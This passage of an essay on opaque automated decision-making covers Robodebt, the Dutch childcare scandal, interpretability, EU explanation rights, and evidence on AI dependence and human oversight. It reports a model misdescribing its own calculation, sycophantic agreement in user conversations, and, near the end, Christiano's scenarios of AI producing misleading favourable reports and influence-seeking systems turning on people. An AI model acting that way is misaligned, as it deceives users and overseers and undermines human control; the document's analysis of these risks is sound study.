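A reader who cares only about results can reject the first premise. Danaher replies that judging by results alone could justify cruelty to witnesses if it produced more accurate verdicts. A fair procedure isn't enough either if it leads to terrible decisions. He thinks legitimacy depends on both, so he concludes that opaque algorithms have a moral drawback, which their benefits may or may not outweigh.

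Danaher illustrates the second premise with an Amazon warehouse. Traditional warehouses keep books with books and DVDs with DVDs, so anyone can learn the layout. Amazon's program assigned each item to whatever shelf had room, then plotted a route for the worker collecting it. The method saved space and time. The workers knew its purpose but could not find anything without the program. Danaher expects public bodies to adopt programs for equally good reasons and drift into a similar position, much as in Kaczynski's argument about dependence.

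The comparison is a little unfair to algorithms, because few citizens could explain their country's tax law before computers arrived. Human judgement is also opaque, since nobody can inspect a judge's brain. But a judge has to give reasons, and a higher court can overturn the decision if those reasons are bad. Danaher similarly thinks citizens must be able to examine and criticise the factors a system uses, not just know that it "finds likely tax evaders", though he does not expect them to read every line of code.

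Danaher sees three obstacles to governments insisting on programs that people can understand. Companies and agencies have strong interests in secrecy, machine learning is hard to interpret, and each new program is built on others by different teams, so the result depends on how they all interact. He also says that making a system easier to interpret seems to involve trade-offs. But one of the papers he cites on this point, by Zeng, Ustun and Rudin, found that simple scoring systems predicted which prisoners would reoffend about as accurately as the most powerful opaque models. The trade-off may therefore be small for decisions that depend on a few facts about a person, as many official decisions do.

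Keeping a person involved does not solve the problem by itself. Danaher borrows three terms from the debate about military robots and applies them to a tax office:

- *Human in the loop.* The program selects people to audit only when an official asks it to.
- *Human on the loop.* The program searches the records continuously and issues recommendations or even summonses, but officials can refuse to carry them out.
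- *Human out of the loop.* The program acts without anyone reviewing its decisions.

In the first two arrangements, an official has the power to reject the program's choice, but has little basis for doing so without seeing the reasons behind that choice. This problem is separate from whether human reviewers catch errors in practice.

### Refusing the system or keeping up with it

Danaher considers two responses, resistance and accommodation, and doubts both. The critic Evgeny Morozov favours resistance and urges people to sabotage such systems. Danaher thinks this would be difficult, because devices that collect data are everywhere and people have stopped noticing them. He also thinks it might be wrong. Algorithms can help an understaffed tax office catch more evaders, which leaves more money for public services, and electricity companies need algorithms to make good use of wind and solar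 power.

Algorithms might even be fairer than human officials. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that taking discretion away from officials protects minorities from the officials' unconscious prejudice. Danaher does not fully accept this, since programmers can build prejudice into the code, but he thinks careful designers might be able to reduce it.

Accommodation means keeping the algorithms while helping people to understand and influence them. Danaher examines several ways to do this:

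- *Human review.* Reviewers cannot assess a system that nobody can interpret. If experts can interpret it, citizens and courts have to trust those experts, and rule by algorithms becomes rule by experts.
- *Modest enhancement of the human mind.* Danaher had suggested in 2013 that drugs or implants could help people take part in public decisions. He now thinks this would be too little, because even the cleverest human cannot follow a program that searches billions of records.
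- *Citizens' own surveillance.* People can record officials with wearable cameras, but a recording does not explain an algorithm.
- *Personal AI assistants.* Most people would depend on someone else to build the assistant, and governments and large companies would still have far more data. Danaher also points to chess teams of people and computers, in which strong players did worse if they second-guessed the machine too often. An assistant might therefore teach people to defer more.

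He thinks the most promising answer combines two of these. The law would limit public bodies to systems that an expert could understand, and enhancement would bring ordinary people up to the expert's level. He is pessimistic about getting the enhancements in time, but the legal limit would be valuable even without them. A citizen who hires a lawyer to challenge a program relies on an expert she has chosen and can dismiss, which is very different from being ruled by experts.

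Danaher mentions Kurzweil when he discusses more radical enhancement, in which people join their minds to computers. He objects that the technology is speculative, and that merging with a computer would not let people understand the systems that govern them unless they also connected their minds to those systems. If everyone did so, it is unclear whether there would still be separate individuals with a right to a say.

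Kurzweil expects people who merge with machines to understand more because their minds will be larger, but Danaher's example of a calculator suggests they may not. Someone who uses a calculator gets the right answer without consciously following the steps, and a brain chip could work the same way. If the chip is part of the person, as Kurzweil expects, its answers may still count as that person's own decisions. But when an official uses the chip to refuse somebody else's benefit, the claimant still needs a reason.

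### Robodebt: a sum that anyone could check

Two scandals help test how much harm opacity itself causes. The first was a scheme, popularly called Robodebt, that the Australian government used between 2015 and 2019 to recover supposed welfare overpayments.

The program took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the result with the income the person had reported while claiming. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, so this method was wrong for anyone whose earnings varied.

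Suppose, with simplified figures, that a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year. She then loses her job and, for the other half, claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100. She correctly reports no income while she claims, so she owes nothing. The program divides her A$26,000 in earnings by the 26 fortnights in the year and treats her as having earned A$1,000 in each. At that income her benefit would have been A$50, so the program calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights she claimed and bills her A$5,850.

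Officials had used averages before, but usually as a reason to investigate further. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, which it later agreed to repay. Two mothers told a royal commission about sons who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. In 2023 Catherine Holmes, who led the commission, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

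The algorithm was simple enough that a schoolchild could do the division. Secrecy made matters worse. Early letters did not explain the averaging, and government lawyers had privately warned in 2014 that the law did not allow debts calculated this way. But many people soon worked out what the program was doing. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled against the method in 2017. The department did not appeal, his decisions stayed unpublished, and the scheme continued for more than two years.

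Robodebt was therefore mainly a bad and unlawful policy. It supports Danaher's claim that people must be able to take part in decisions, since recipients could not get the government to listen. But it also shows that people can lose that ability even when the algorithm is easy to understand.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Machine learning played a larger part in the Netherlands, where the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. From 2013, the authority used a model trained on past applications for childcare benefit to give each new application a risk score. Officials then checked the highest-scoring applications. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

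Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials received no information about why an application had scored highly. They were in the loop, in Danaher's terms, but could not tell whether a high score reflected a suspicious claim or merely the applicant's foreign nationality. The case also counts against Zarsky's hope that automation will protect minorities, because the designers set the program to treat nationality as a reason for suspicion.

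The authority used the score to choose whom to check, but a harsh rule made the checks ruinous. Parents had to pay a small share of their childcare costs themselves. If they could not prove that they had paid all of it, the authority reclaimed the whole benefit for the year. A family that had not paid €500 could have to return €10,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this interpretation of the law until October 2019. Many families lost their savings, jobs or homes, and people with migrant backgrounds and low incomes suffered most. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and by 2025 it had recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims.

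All of Burrell's causes were present. The model was hard to interpret, its users lacked the means to question it, and the authority hid so much that some parents who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. Bad policy still caused most of the harm. Choosing families by lottery would have ended the discrimination, but the all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined the families chosen. Investigators also found many victims without the model, by pursuing every parent who used a childcare agency under suspicion.

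In both countries, a clearer algorithm would have helped people notice the injustice sooner, but someone would still have had to change the policy. Opacity matters most when the policy is sound and the error is in the model, because critics may then have no unlawful rule to find.

### Looking inside a language model

Large language models have billions of connection strengths that no person chose, and they are far harder to interpret than the Dutch risk model. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers do.

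Researchers have had some success in tracing how models reach their answers. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found a pattern of activity inside the network that represented Texas and led to the answer, Austin. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered Sacramento. Changing the supposed cause changed the result as expected, which is stronger evidence than a plausible explanation alone.

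The same researchers showed why a model's explanation of its own calculation may be wrong. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, its reply described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the one. The model had learned to write a good explanation of addition, which is a different skill from reporting its own calculation.

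These methods cannot yet explain the decisions that matter to an agency. The researchers said their technique gave a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each prompt took hours to analyze, even when it was only tens of words long, whereas a benefit claim may include dozens of pages of letters and medical notes. Finding a pattern for nationality that affects the result is good evidence of discrimination, but failing to find one does not rule it out, because the model may be using nationality in a form the researchers missed, such as a combination of name and address.

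Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to make them easier to check. Several reports in 2026 warned that this written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to how models reach their answers.

An agency can still learn a lot without looking inside the model. It could run a thousand real applications through the model twice, changing only the applicant's nationality the second time. If the scores changed, nationality would be affecting them. This test would have exposed the problem in the Dutch model. However, it would miss discrimination based on details correlated with nationality unless the testers changed those too.

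### A right to an explanation

A 1995 European Union directive limited decisions based solely on automated processing. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The EU's highest court interpreted that phrase in a dispute over a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month.

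An Austrian phone company had refused a customer because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law by not explaining the assessment properly, and another Austrian court then asked what the company had to do. The ruling of February 2025, which the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises, gives three main answers:

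- The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how.
- Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it is not a concise and intelligible explanation. It could be appropriate to tell her how different data would have changed the result.
- A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law may not exclude such information as a rule.

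For instance, a scoring company might tell a customer that the program would have approved her if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. The company can find this out by changing one input and running the program again, even if nobody understands how the program works internally. The customer could then check whether the company had the right address, or argue that moving house is weak evidence of whether someone will pay a €10 bill.

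The ruling therefore deals sensibly with both secrecy and lack of skill, and it gives people some of what Danaher demands even when the model is opaque. It works best for systems with a short list of inputs. If a language model reads a long file, a great many details could be changed, and an explanation that mentions one may leave out others that mattered just as much.

The EU's AI Act adds a right that also covers decisions in which a person has the final say. Under Article 86 (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*), people can ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment,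 education, policing and access to essential services, but only where EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

Article 86 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but people may get little use from it until 2 December 2027. An amending law, in the text from the Council of the European Union (2026), postpones the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk until that date but does not postpone Article 86 itself. Anyone who invokes the right before then is relying on a category whose defining rules do not yet apply, and it is unclear how a court would respond.

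The Act will not cover high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date unless their designs change significantly. However, suppliers and users of such systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits claimant assessed by an older program may have to wait until then for an explanation, unless the GDPR already gives her a right to one.

Even with these rights in full force, the AI Act might not have covered Robodebt, because the Act does not count a program that only follows rules written by people as AI. The GDPR would have been more useful, since an honest explanation of the debt would have revealed the division by 26.

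The Dutch case would have been harder. The model selected people for checks and officials made the final decision, so the tax authority could have argued that the selection had no significant effect of its own. An explanation to one parent also would not have shown how the system treated thousands of others. The Dutch data protection authority had to investigate the tax authority's whole system to establish, in 2020, that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

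## How far do people already depend on AI decisions, and can they withdraw?

A right to an explanation does little for people who never question a machine's decisions or could not manage without it. To find out how common such people are, researchers have to distinguish use, reliance and dependence. A driver who switches on satellite navigation every morning uses it. If she follows its directions past a road-closed sign, she relies on it too much. She depends on it only if, when it breaks down, she can't get to work without unacceptable trouble or expense.

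Surveys and usage logs measure use. Researchers measure reliance by giving people advice of known quality and counting how often they accept bad advice and reject good advice. They can measure dependence only by taking the system away and seeing what happens.

### What adoption figures leave out

ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). In a 2026 survey cited in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), over 70 per cent of software developers said they used AI every day. In a survey cited in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), 88 per cent of undergraduates had used AI for assessed work.

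These figures do not distinguish a student who asks for a synonym from one who hands in a generated essay, and they provide little evidence about whether people have alternatives. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations. About 29 per cent sought practical guidance, 24 per cent information and 24 per cent help with writing. Most people could get these elsewhere, though more slowly. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* puts the share of ChatGPT users who depend on it for a wide range of tasks at around 10 per cent, but people who use it for many tasks may still be able to do them without it.

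Adoption surveys that cover only the public's own AI use will also miss an agency's dependence on a program. The Australians who received Robodebt letters, for example, had never used the program that calculated their debts.

### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should overrule it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

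Doctors follow wrong advice from language models even after training. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, and gave them six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the doctors saw accurate recommendations, and their diagnostic accuracy was 85 per cent. The others saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and their accuracy was 73 per cent. The experiment is good evidence that a fluent wrong answer can mislead a trained doctor. It doesn't show how often this happens in practice, since a good model would not be wrong in half of all cases.

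People may also accept wrong answers because checking them is tedious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Someone who skips a tedious check may not trust the AI much, so making corrections easier could help them more than a warning about AI. According to *Trusting the Tool*, asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. Explanations reduce it when checking an answer is easier than solving the problem alone, but they can also increase it.

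People can also rely on AI too little. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave difficult diagnostic cases to 50 American doctors. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, and those who could not scored 74 per cent. GPT-4 on its own scored about 16 points more than the doctors without it. This may be partly because the researchers wrote better prompts than the doctors did, but some doctors probably also kept their own diagnosis when the model's was better.

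Telling doctors to trust AI less in general would therefore prevent some mistakes and cause others. Doctors need a way to tell which answers are wrong, and they can't get that from a general attitude towards AI, whether suspicious or enthusiastic.

### Signs of dependence in real conversations

Experiments last an hour or two, so they cannot show whether people organise their lives around AI. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One AI model filtered out conversations that had little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model then rated the rest for several patterns, on a scale from none to severe.

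On the scale for reliance and dependency, "none" means the user functions normally without AI, "moderate" means the user struggles to function without it and becomes distressed when it is unavailable, and "severe" means the user cannot function without it. Some users in the severe group asked whether to shower or eat first, and worried about reaching their message limits. Anthropic estimates that about 1 conversation in 2,500 was severe, or roughly 600 in the sample, and about 1 in 150 was mild.

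The researchers were mainly interested in "disempowerment", by which they meant that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or with actions that go against their values. They could seldom observe this directly, so they measured the potential for it:

- *False beliefs.* About 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential, most often because Claude agreed too readily with what the user already thought.
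- *Value judgements.* The rate was about 1 in 2,100. Users asked Claude to rule on whether a partner was "toxic", for example.
- *Actions.* The rate was about 1 in 6,000. Claude typically wrote a complete message to a lover or relative, and the user sent it.

Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them more highly than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had gone against their own values by acting on Claude's words or moral judgements, and some wrote that they should have followed their intuition. But users who had adopted a false belief and acted on it remained satisfied. A company that trains its model on users' immediate approval could therefore encourage dependence without intending to.

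Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. This may reflect a change in who leaves ratings rather than in how people use AI.

The low rates are reassuring about ordinary users, but they provide almost no evidence about dependence at work. A programmer who could not do her job without Claude would mostly have technical conversations, which the filter removed. The ratings are also rough. More than 95 per cent of them were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". It is also impossible to tell from a single conversation how someone would cope without Claude.

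### Do people lose their skills?

Deskilling, the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work, would make withdrawal harder each year. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

In *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced Polish doctors performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months after. If AI caused the fall, a few months of using it led the doctors to miss adenomas in about 60 of every 1,000 patients they examined without it.

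But the study was observational, so the doctors may have seen different patients in the two periods, or something else may have changed between them. There is some reason to suspect this, because when the doctors used AI in the second period, they found adenomas in only about 25 per cent of patients, fewer than they had found unaided a few months before. Lost skill alone would not easily explain this, since the AI was there to compensate for it.

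*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The trial measured how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
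| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The trial is the better test of withdrawal because it actually took the AI away, but six experienced doctors are too few to settle the matter. Within the trial's margin of error, their detection rate could have fallen from 28 per cent to about 23 per cent. The AI hadn't improved these doctors' results either, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything.

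Trainees may even benefit from using AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on their own, although this was a retrospective study of only six people.

AI may also keep people from acquiring skills in the first place. In a 2026 experiment, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50 per cent on a quiz about the library afterwards, against 67 per cent for those without one. They finished only about two minutes sooner, and that time difference could be due to chance. Participants who used the assistant mainly to ask about concepts learned much more than those who had it write the code.

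A larger experiment also suggests that the design of the tool matters. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Pupils who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did 17 per cent worse than the control group when they took an exam without it. Pupils whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did about as well as the control group.

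Not every lost skill matters. Sharma and colleagues give the example of navigating by the stars, which few people need now that they have satellite navigation. A skill matters more when people need it to notice a machine's mistakes, and AI laws often depend on people noticing them.

### Can a human reviewer catch the mistakes?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) adds that under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. For Annex III systems, these duties also start in December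 2027.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires more than a person who signs off each decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that the GDPR's rule against decisions based "solely" on automated processing seems to require a human in the loop, but that person may only rubber-stamp the output. Someone who monitors the whole system and can intervene may protect people better.

The evidence on how well people check AI decisions is mixed. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. The AI may still have prevented more errors than it caused, but the clinicians often failed to catch its mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes similar failures. Dermatologists became less accurate when they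 saw a wrong answer from an AI, and in another experiment a risk score did not improve people's decisions and sometimes widened the racial disparity in them.

Reviewers did better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-welfare hotline used a program that scored the risk to each child. A technical fault made some scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that the staff were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when its score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The staff had other evidence from the caller and the family's records. The Dutch officials who received a risk score without any reasons had much less information for judging it.

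Reviewers also have to leave correct decisions alone, or they can add more errors than they remove. Suppose a program gets 20 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, and a reviewer corrects half of those. If she also overturns 2 per cent of the 980 correct decisions, she adds about 20 errors, and the total rises from 20 to about 30.

Confirming that the post exists does not show that an organisation has such a reviewer. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) compares checklists with experiments in which overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether the overseers notice bad outputs and override them correctly. The experiments cost more, but only they measure what Article 14 is supposed to achieve. An agency could run one cheaply by planting known errors among its ordinary cases, as airport security services do when they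 test screeners with fake weapons.

### Code that nobody reads

In software companies, AI can produce work faster than people can check it. Programmers submit changes as "pull requests", which a colleague normally reads before they become part of the product. A study by He and colleagues covered 802 developers at a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output within a year. The company reached the target in the tenth month, by which time it labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI.

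The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 by April 2026. The number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase. Reviewers commented on more pull requests, about 65 for every 39 before, but they could not keep up.

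The code did not get noticeably worse. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and a bug fix was no more likely than a new feature to follow soon after a change written by AI. Perhaps the automated reviewers were good, or human reviewers had never caught many problems. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss problems that emerge slowly, such as code that is hard to maintain, and that the company was unusually keen to adopt AI and set no limit on spending on AI tools.

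A larger study, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), examined between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests a quarter. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no traces of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. That gap disappeared when the study weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among the heavily automated contributors whom the study calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. AI agents were not yet in use in early 2024, so these contributors were already getting less review than others before agents arrived.

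A company can run code that none of its staff have read, as long as the code works. But when the code needs changing, the staff may need AI to explain it to them, which is an everyday example of the second step in Kaczynski's argument.

### What happens when the AI goes away?

Developers can switch their systems off. On 12 June 2026 the American government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It restored access on 1 July. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks that summer and announced a broader pause in September.

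These cases show that people can stop an AI system once it is running, but they are weak tests of dependence. The suspended models were only days old, so hardly any businesses or benefits offices had come to depend on them. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also says that Anthropic's other models remained available. The training pauses delayed future models, but people kept the products they already used. No study seems to have measured how the suspension affected Fable 5's users.

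Short outages provide better evidence. *AIDA* (2026) records 709 disruptions at 17 AI companies and examines how outages at OpenAI affected people who write automatic trading programs for the Ethereum blockchain. During those outages, they released about a third fewer new programs than usual, although the true fall could be anywhere from 6 to 52 per cent. Programs already running traded as normal, and the delayed releases caught up on the third day. These programmers evidently used AI to write their software but not to run it, so the outages did little more than delay their work. If a firm used AI to make the trades themselves, an outage could also interrupt its trading.

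A longer interruption came in spring 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. According to *Beyond Code* (2025), the productivity of novice programmers fell by 15.2 per cent and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended, while more experienced programmers saw no significant change. But the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the same ban and found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better work, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The two studies disagree too much for either to be a safe basis for a claim about who depends on AI. Italians could also get round the block with software that disguised their location.

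Zhao and colleagues paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day, assigned at random, and blocked 36 AI services in their browsers. The fourteen-day group did not spend significantly more or less time working. They saw more people in person and became slightly less lonely, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Some asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI.

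The result suggests that many regular users can stop for two weeks without much trouble, and may even benefit. However, time spent working doesn't show how much work people got done. The study also admitted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week. Anyone who stood to lose more than that had good reason to refuse, so the study left out the people most likely to be dependent. Researchers could measure dependence by asking a random sample of users how much money they would need to give up AI for a month, then paying some of them that amount to do it. This would show how many people are dependent and how badly.

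Heavier users found withdrawal harder in a small South Korean study by Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* Ten students and professionals who often used language models went without them for four working days and kept diaries. They postponed tasks, accepted lower standards and misjudged how long their work would take. One described himself as a developer who could not even catch a bug. Another said she would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week. Participants also reported understanding their work better and feeling more strongly that it was their own. Ten volunteers cannot show how common these experiences are, but their accounts show that people can get through four days without AI and still depend on it, because they can postpone work they cannot do alone.

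People can withdraw from an AI system easily largely because they can switch to another. When one of the Korean participants wanted a second opinion, she normally switched from ChatGPT to a rival rather than ask a person. Switching works as long as the rivals don't fail at the same time. In November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and many other services at once.

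There is very little evidence about whether institutions can withdraw from AI decisions. Australia ended Robodebt and the Dutch tax authority stopped using its risk model, and both countries continued to pay benefits. But those programs did only part of the work, and thousands of officials still knew how to do the rest. Withdrawal would be harder for an agency like the invented one, which no longer has such staff, and no published study seems to have tested one. Hospitals already rehearse working on paper in case their computers fail. An agency could similarly have its staff decide a week's claims without the program, to find out before a fault occurs whether they can.

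## Does talk of a singularity help or hinder the control of automated decisions?

A benefits agency's dependence on its software has little to do with when, or whether, machines surpass people. Some critics conclude that talk of a singularity distracts from the control of automated decisions. Others think humanity could lose control of its future precisely by handing over such decisions slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect institutions to manage AI much as they managed electricity.

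### Clueless machines and inevitable futures

In *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (Edge, 2015), the philosopher Daniel Dennett compared the singularity to an urban legend. He granted that it was possible in principle, but thought the alarm distracted people from the more immediate danger of handing control to "artificial agents that can't think". Each step towards this makes sense on its own. People use calculators to multiply large numbers, and a doctor who overrules a more reliable diagnostic program risks a malpractice suit. Dennett saw nothing wrong with delegating drudgery as long as people did not overestimate the machines and kept using their own skills.

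Dennett repeated the warning in his 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*. In a passage quoted by Philosophy Break, he says the real danger is that people will overestimate their latest tools, "prematurely ceding authority to them far beyond their competence". Robodebt, with its simple division by 26, fits this description. The warning applies less well to a program that is better than the staff, and in that case Dennett's second condition, about keeping skills in use, matters more.

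The computer scientist Jaron Lanier objects to the forecast because of its effect on people who believe it. In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), he denied that technology creates itself and argued that people who treat it as an autonomous force give up responsibility for what they build. Kurzweil's view that nobody will be able to shut AI down is open to this objection. An official who thinks automation is inevitable has little reason to ask whether her agency should buy a particular program.

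Expectations can change events. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the example of a bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. He thinks the expectation of superhuman AI could disrupt society before any such AI exists. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that belief in an approaching singularity has already shaped investment and government policy. But an expectation can also provoke resistance, so it is not necessarily self-fulfilling.

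Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres attack the ideology behind the forecasts. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they trace the pursuit of AGI to a family of movements that includes transhumanism, Kurzweil's singularitarianism and longtermism, which gives great weight to people in the far future. They find the roots of these movements in twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the promise of utopia makes present harms, such as discrimination and the exploitation of data labelers, seem minor.

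A forecast with disreputable origins can still be correct, and the people in the bundle disagree about a great deal. Kurzweil looks forward to merging with the machines, whereas Yudkowsky fears they will kill everyone. Gebru and Torres have a stronger argument, about engineering, that doesn't depend on this history. Engineers can test a system properly only if they know what it is for, and nobody can say what would count as a complete test of a machine that is supposed to do everything. Gebru and Torres therefore recommend systems with a narrow, well-defined purpose.

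The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from AI's immediate harms in three survey experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risks from AI made participants more worried about those risks but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more in any case. This counts against the claim that the public can only worry about one thing at a time. Legislators and research funders might still neglect present harms, because they have limited time and money to divide.

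Singularity forecasts have also prompted calls for regulation. In 2017 Elon Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was an existential risk and that they should begin to regulate it. The philosopher Don Howard, who thought Musk was wrong, traced this argument to Kurzweil's singularity.

The best reply to the distraction critique is that governments need a long time to prepare. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions with Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's main duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027. If human-level machines arrived in 2029 and a government only then began a law that took as long, its rules would take effect in late 2035. That delay is a good reason to start early even if 2029 seems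 unlikely, but it doesn't justify putting off audits and appeals, which would be useful with or without a singularity.

### What happens when institutions stop needing people?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, described in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) two ways of losing control that do not begin with a sudden takeover.

In the first, machine learning makes institutions much better at reaching the goals they can measure, but not the goals they care about. It is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than to reduce crime. Suppose an agency judges its benefits software by the number of successful appeals. The software wrongly refuses 1,000 people, half of them appeal and win, and the agency records 500 errors. A later version writes such discouraging letters that only one person in ten appeals. It could wrongly refuse 3,000 people, and the agency would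 record only 300 errors.

People can correct a bad measure once they notice it, but Christiano worries that they will also rely on AI to tell them how things are going. He expects that systems trained to produce favorable reports will become better at doing so than people are at finding the truth. Companies, governments and voters would then keep making decisions, but those decisions would have less and less effect on where society was heading.

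In his second scenario, training could unintentionally favour systems that seek influence, because they may behave well as the best way to gain more of it. A war, a natural disaster or a serious software fault might then make bad behaviour a better way to gain influence. If many automated systems failed together, people who depended on them might be unable to recover. This scenario would require systems with goals of their own, whereas the first requires only bad measures and strong optimisation.

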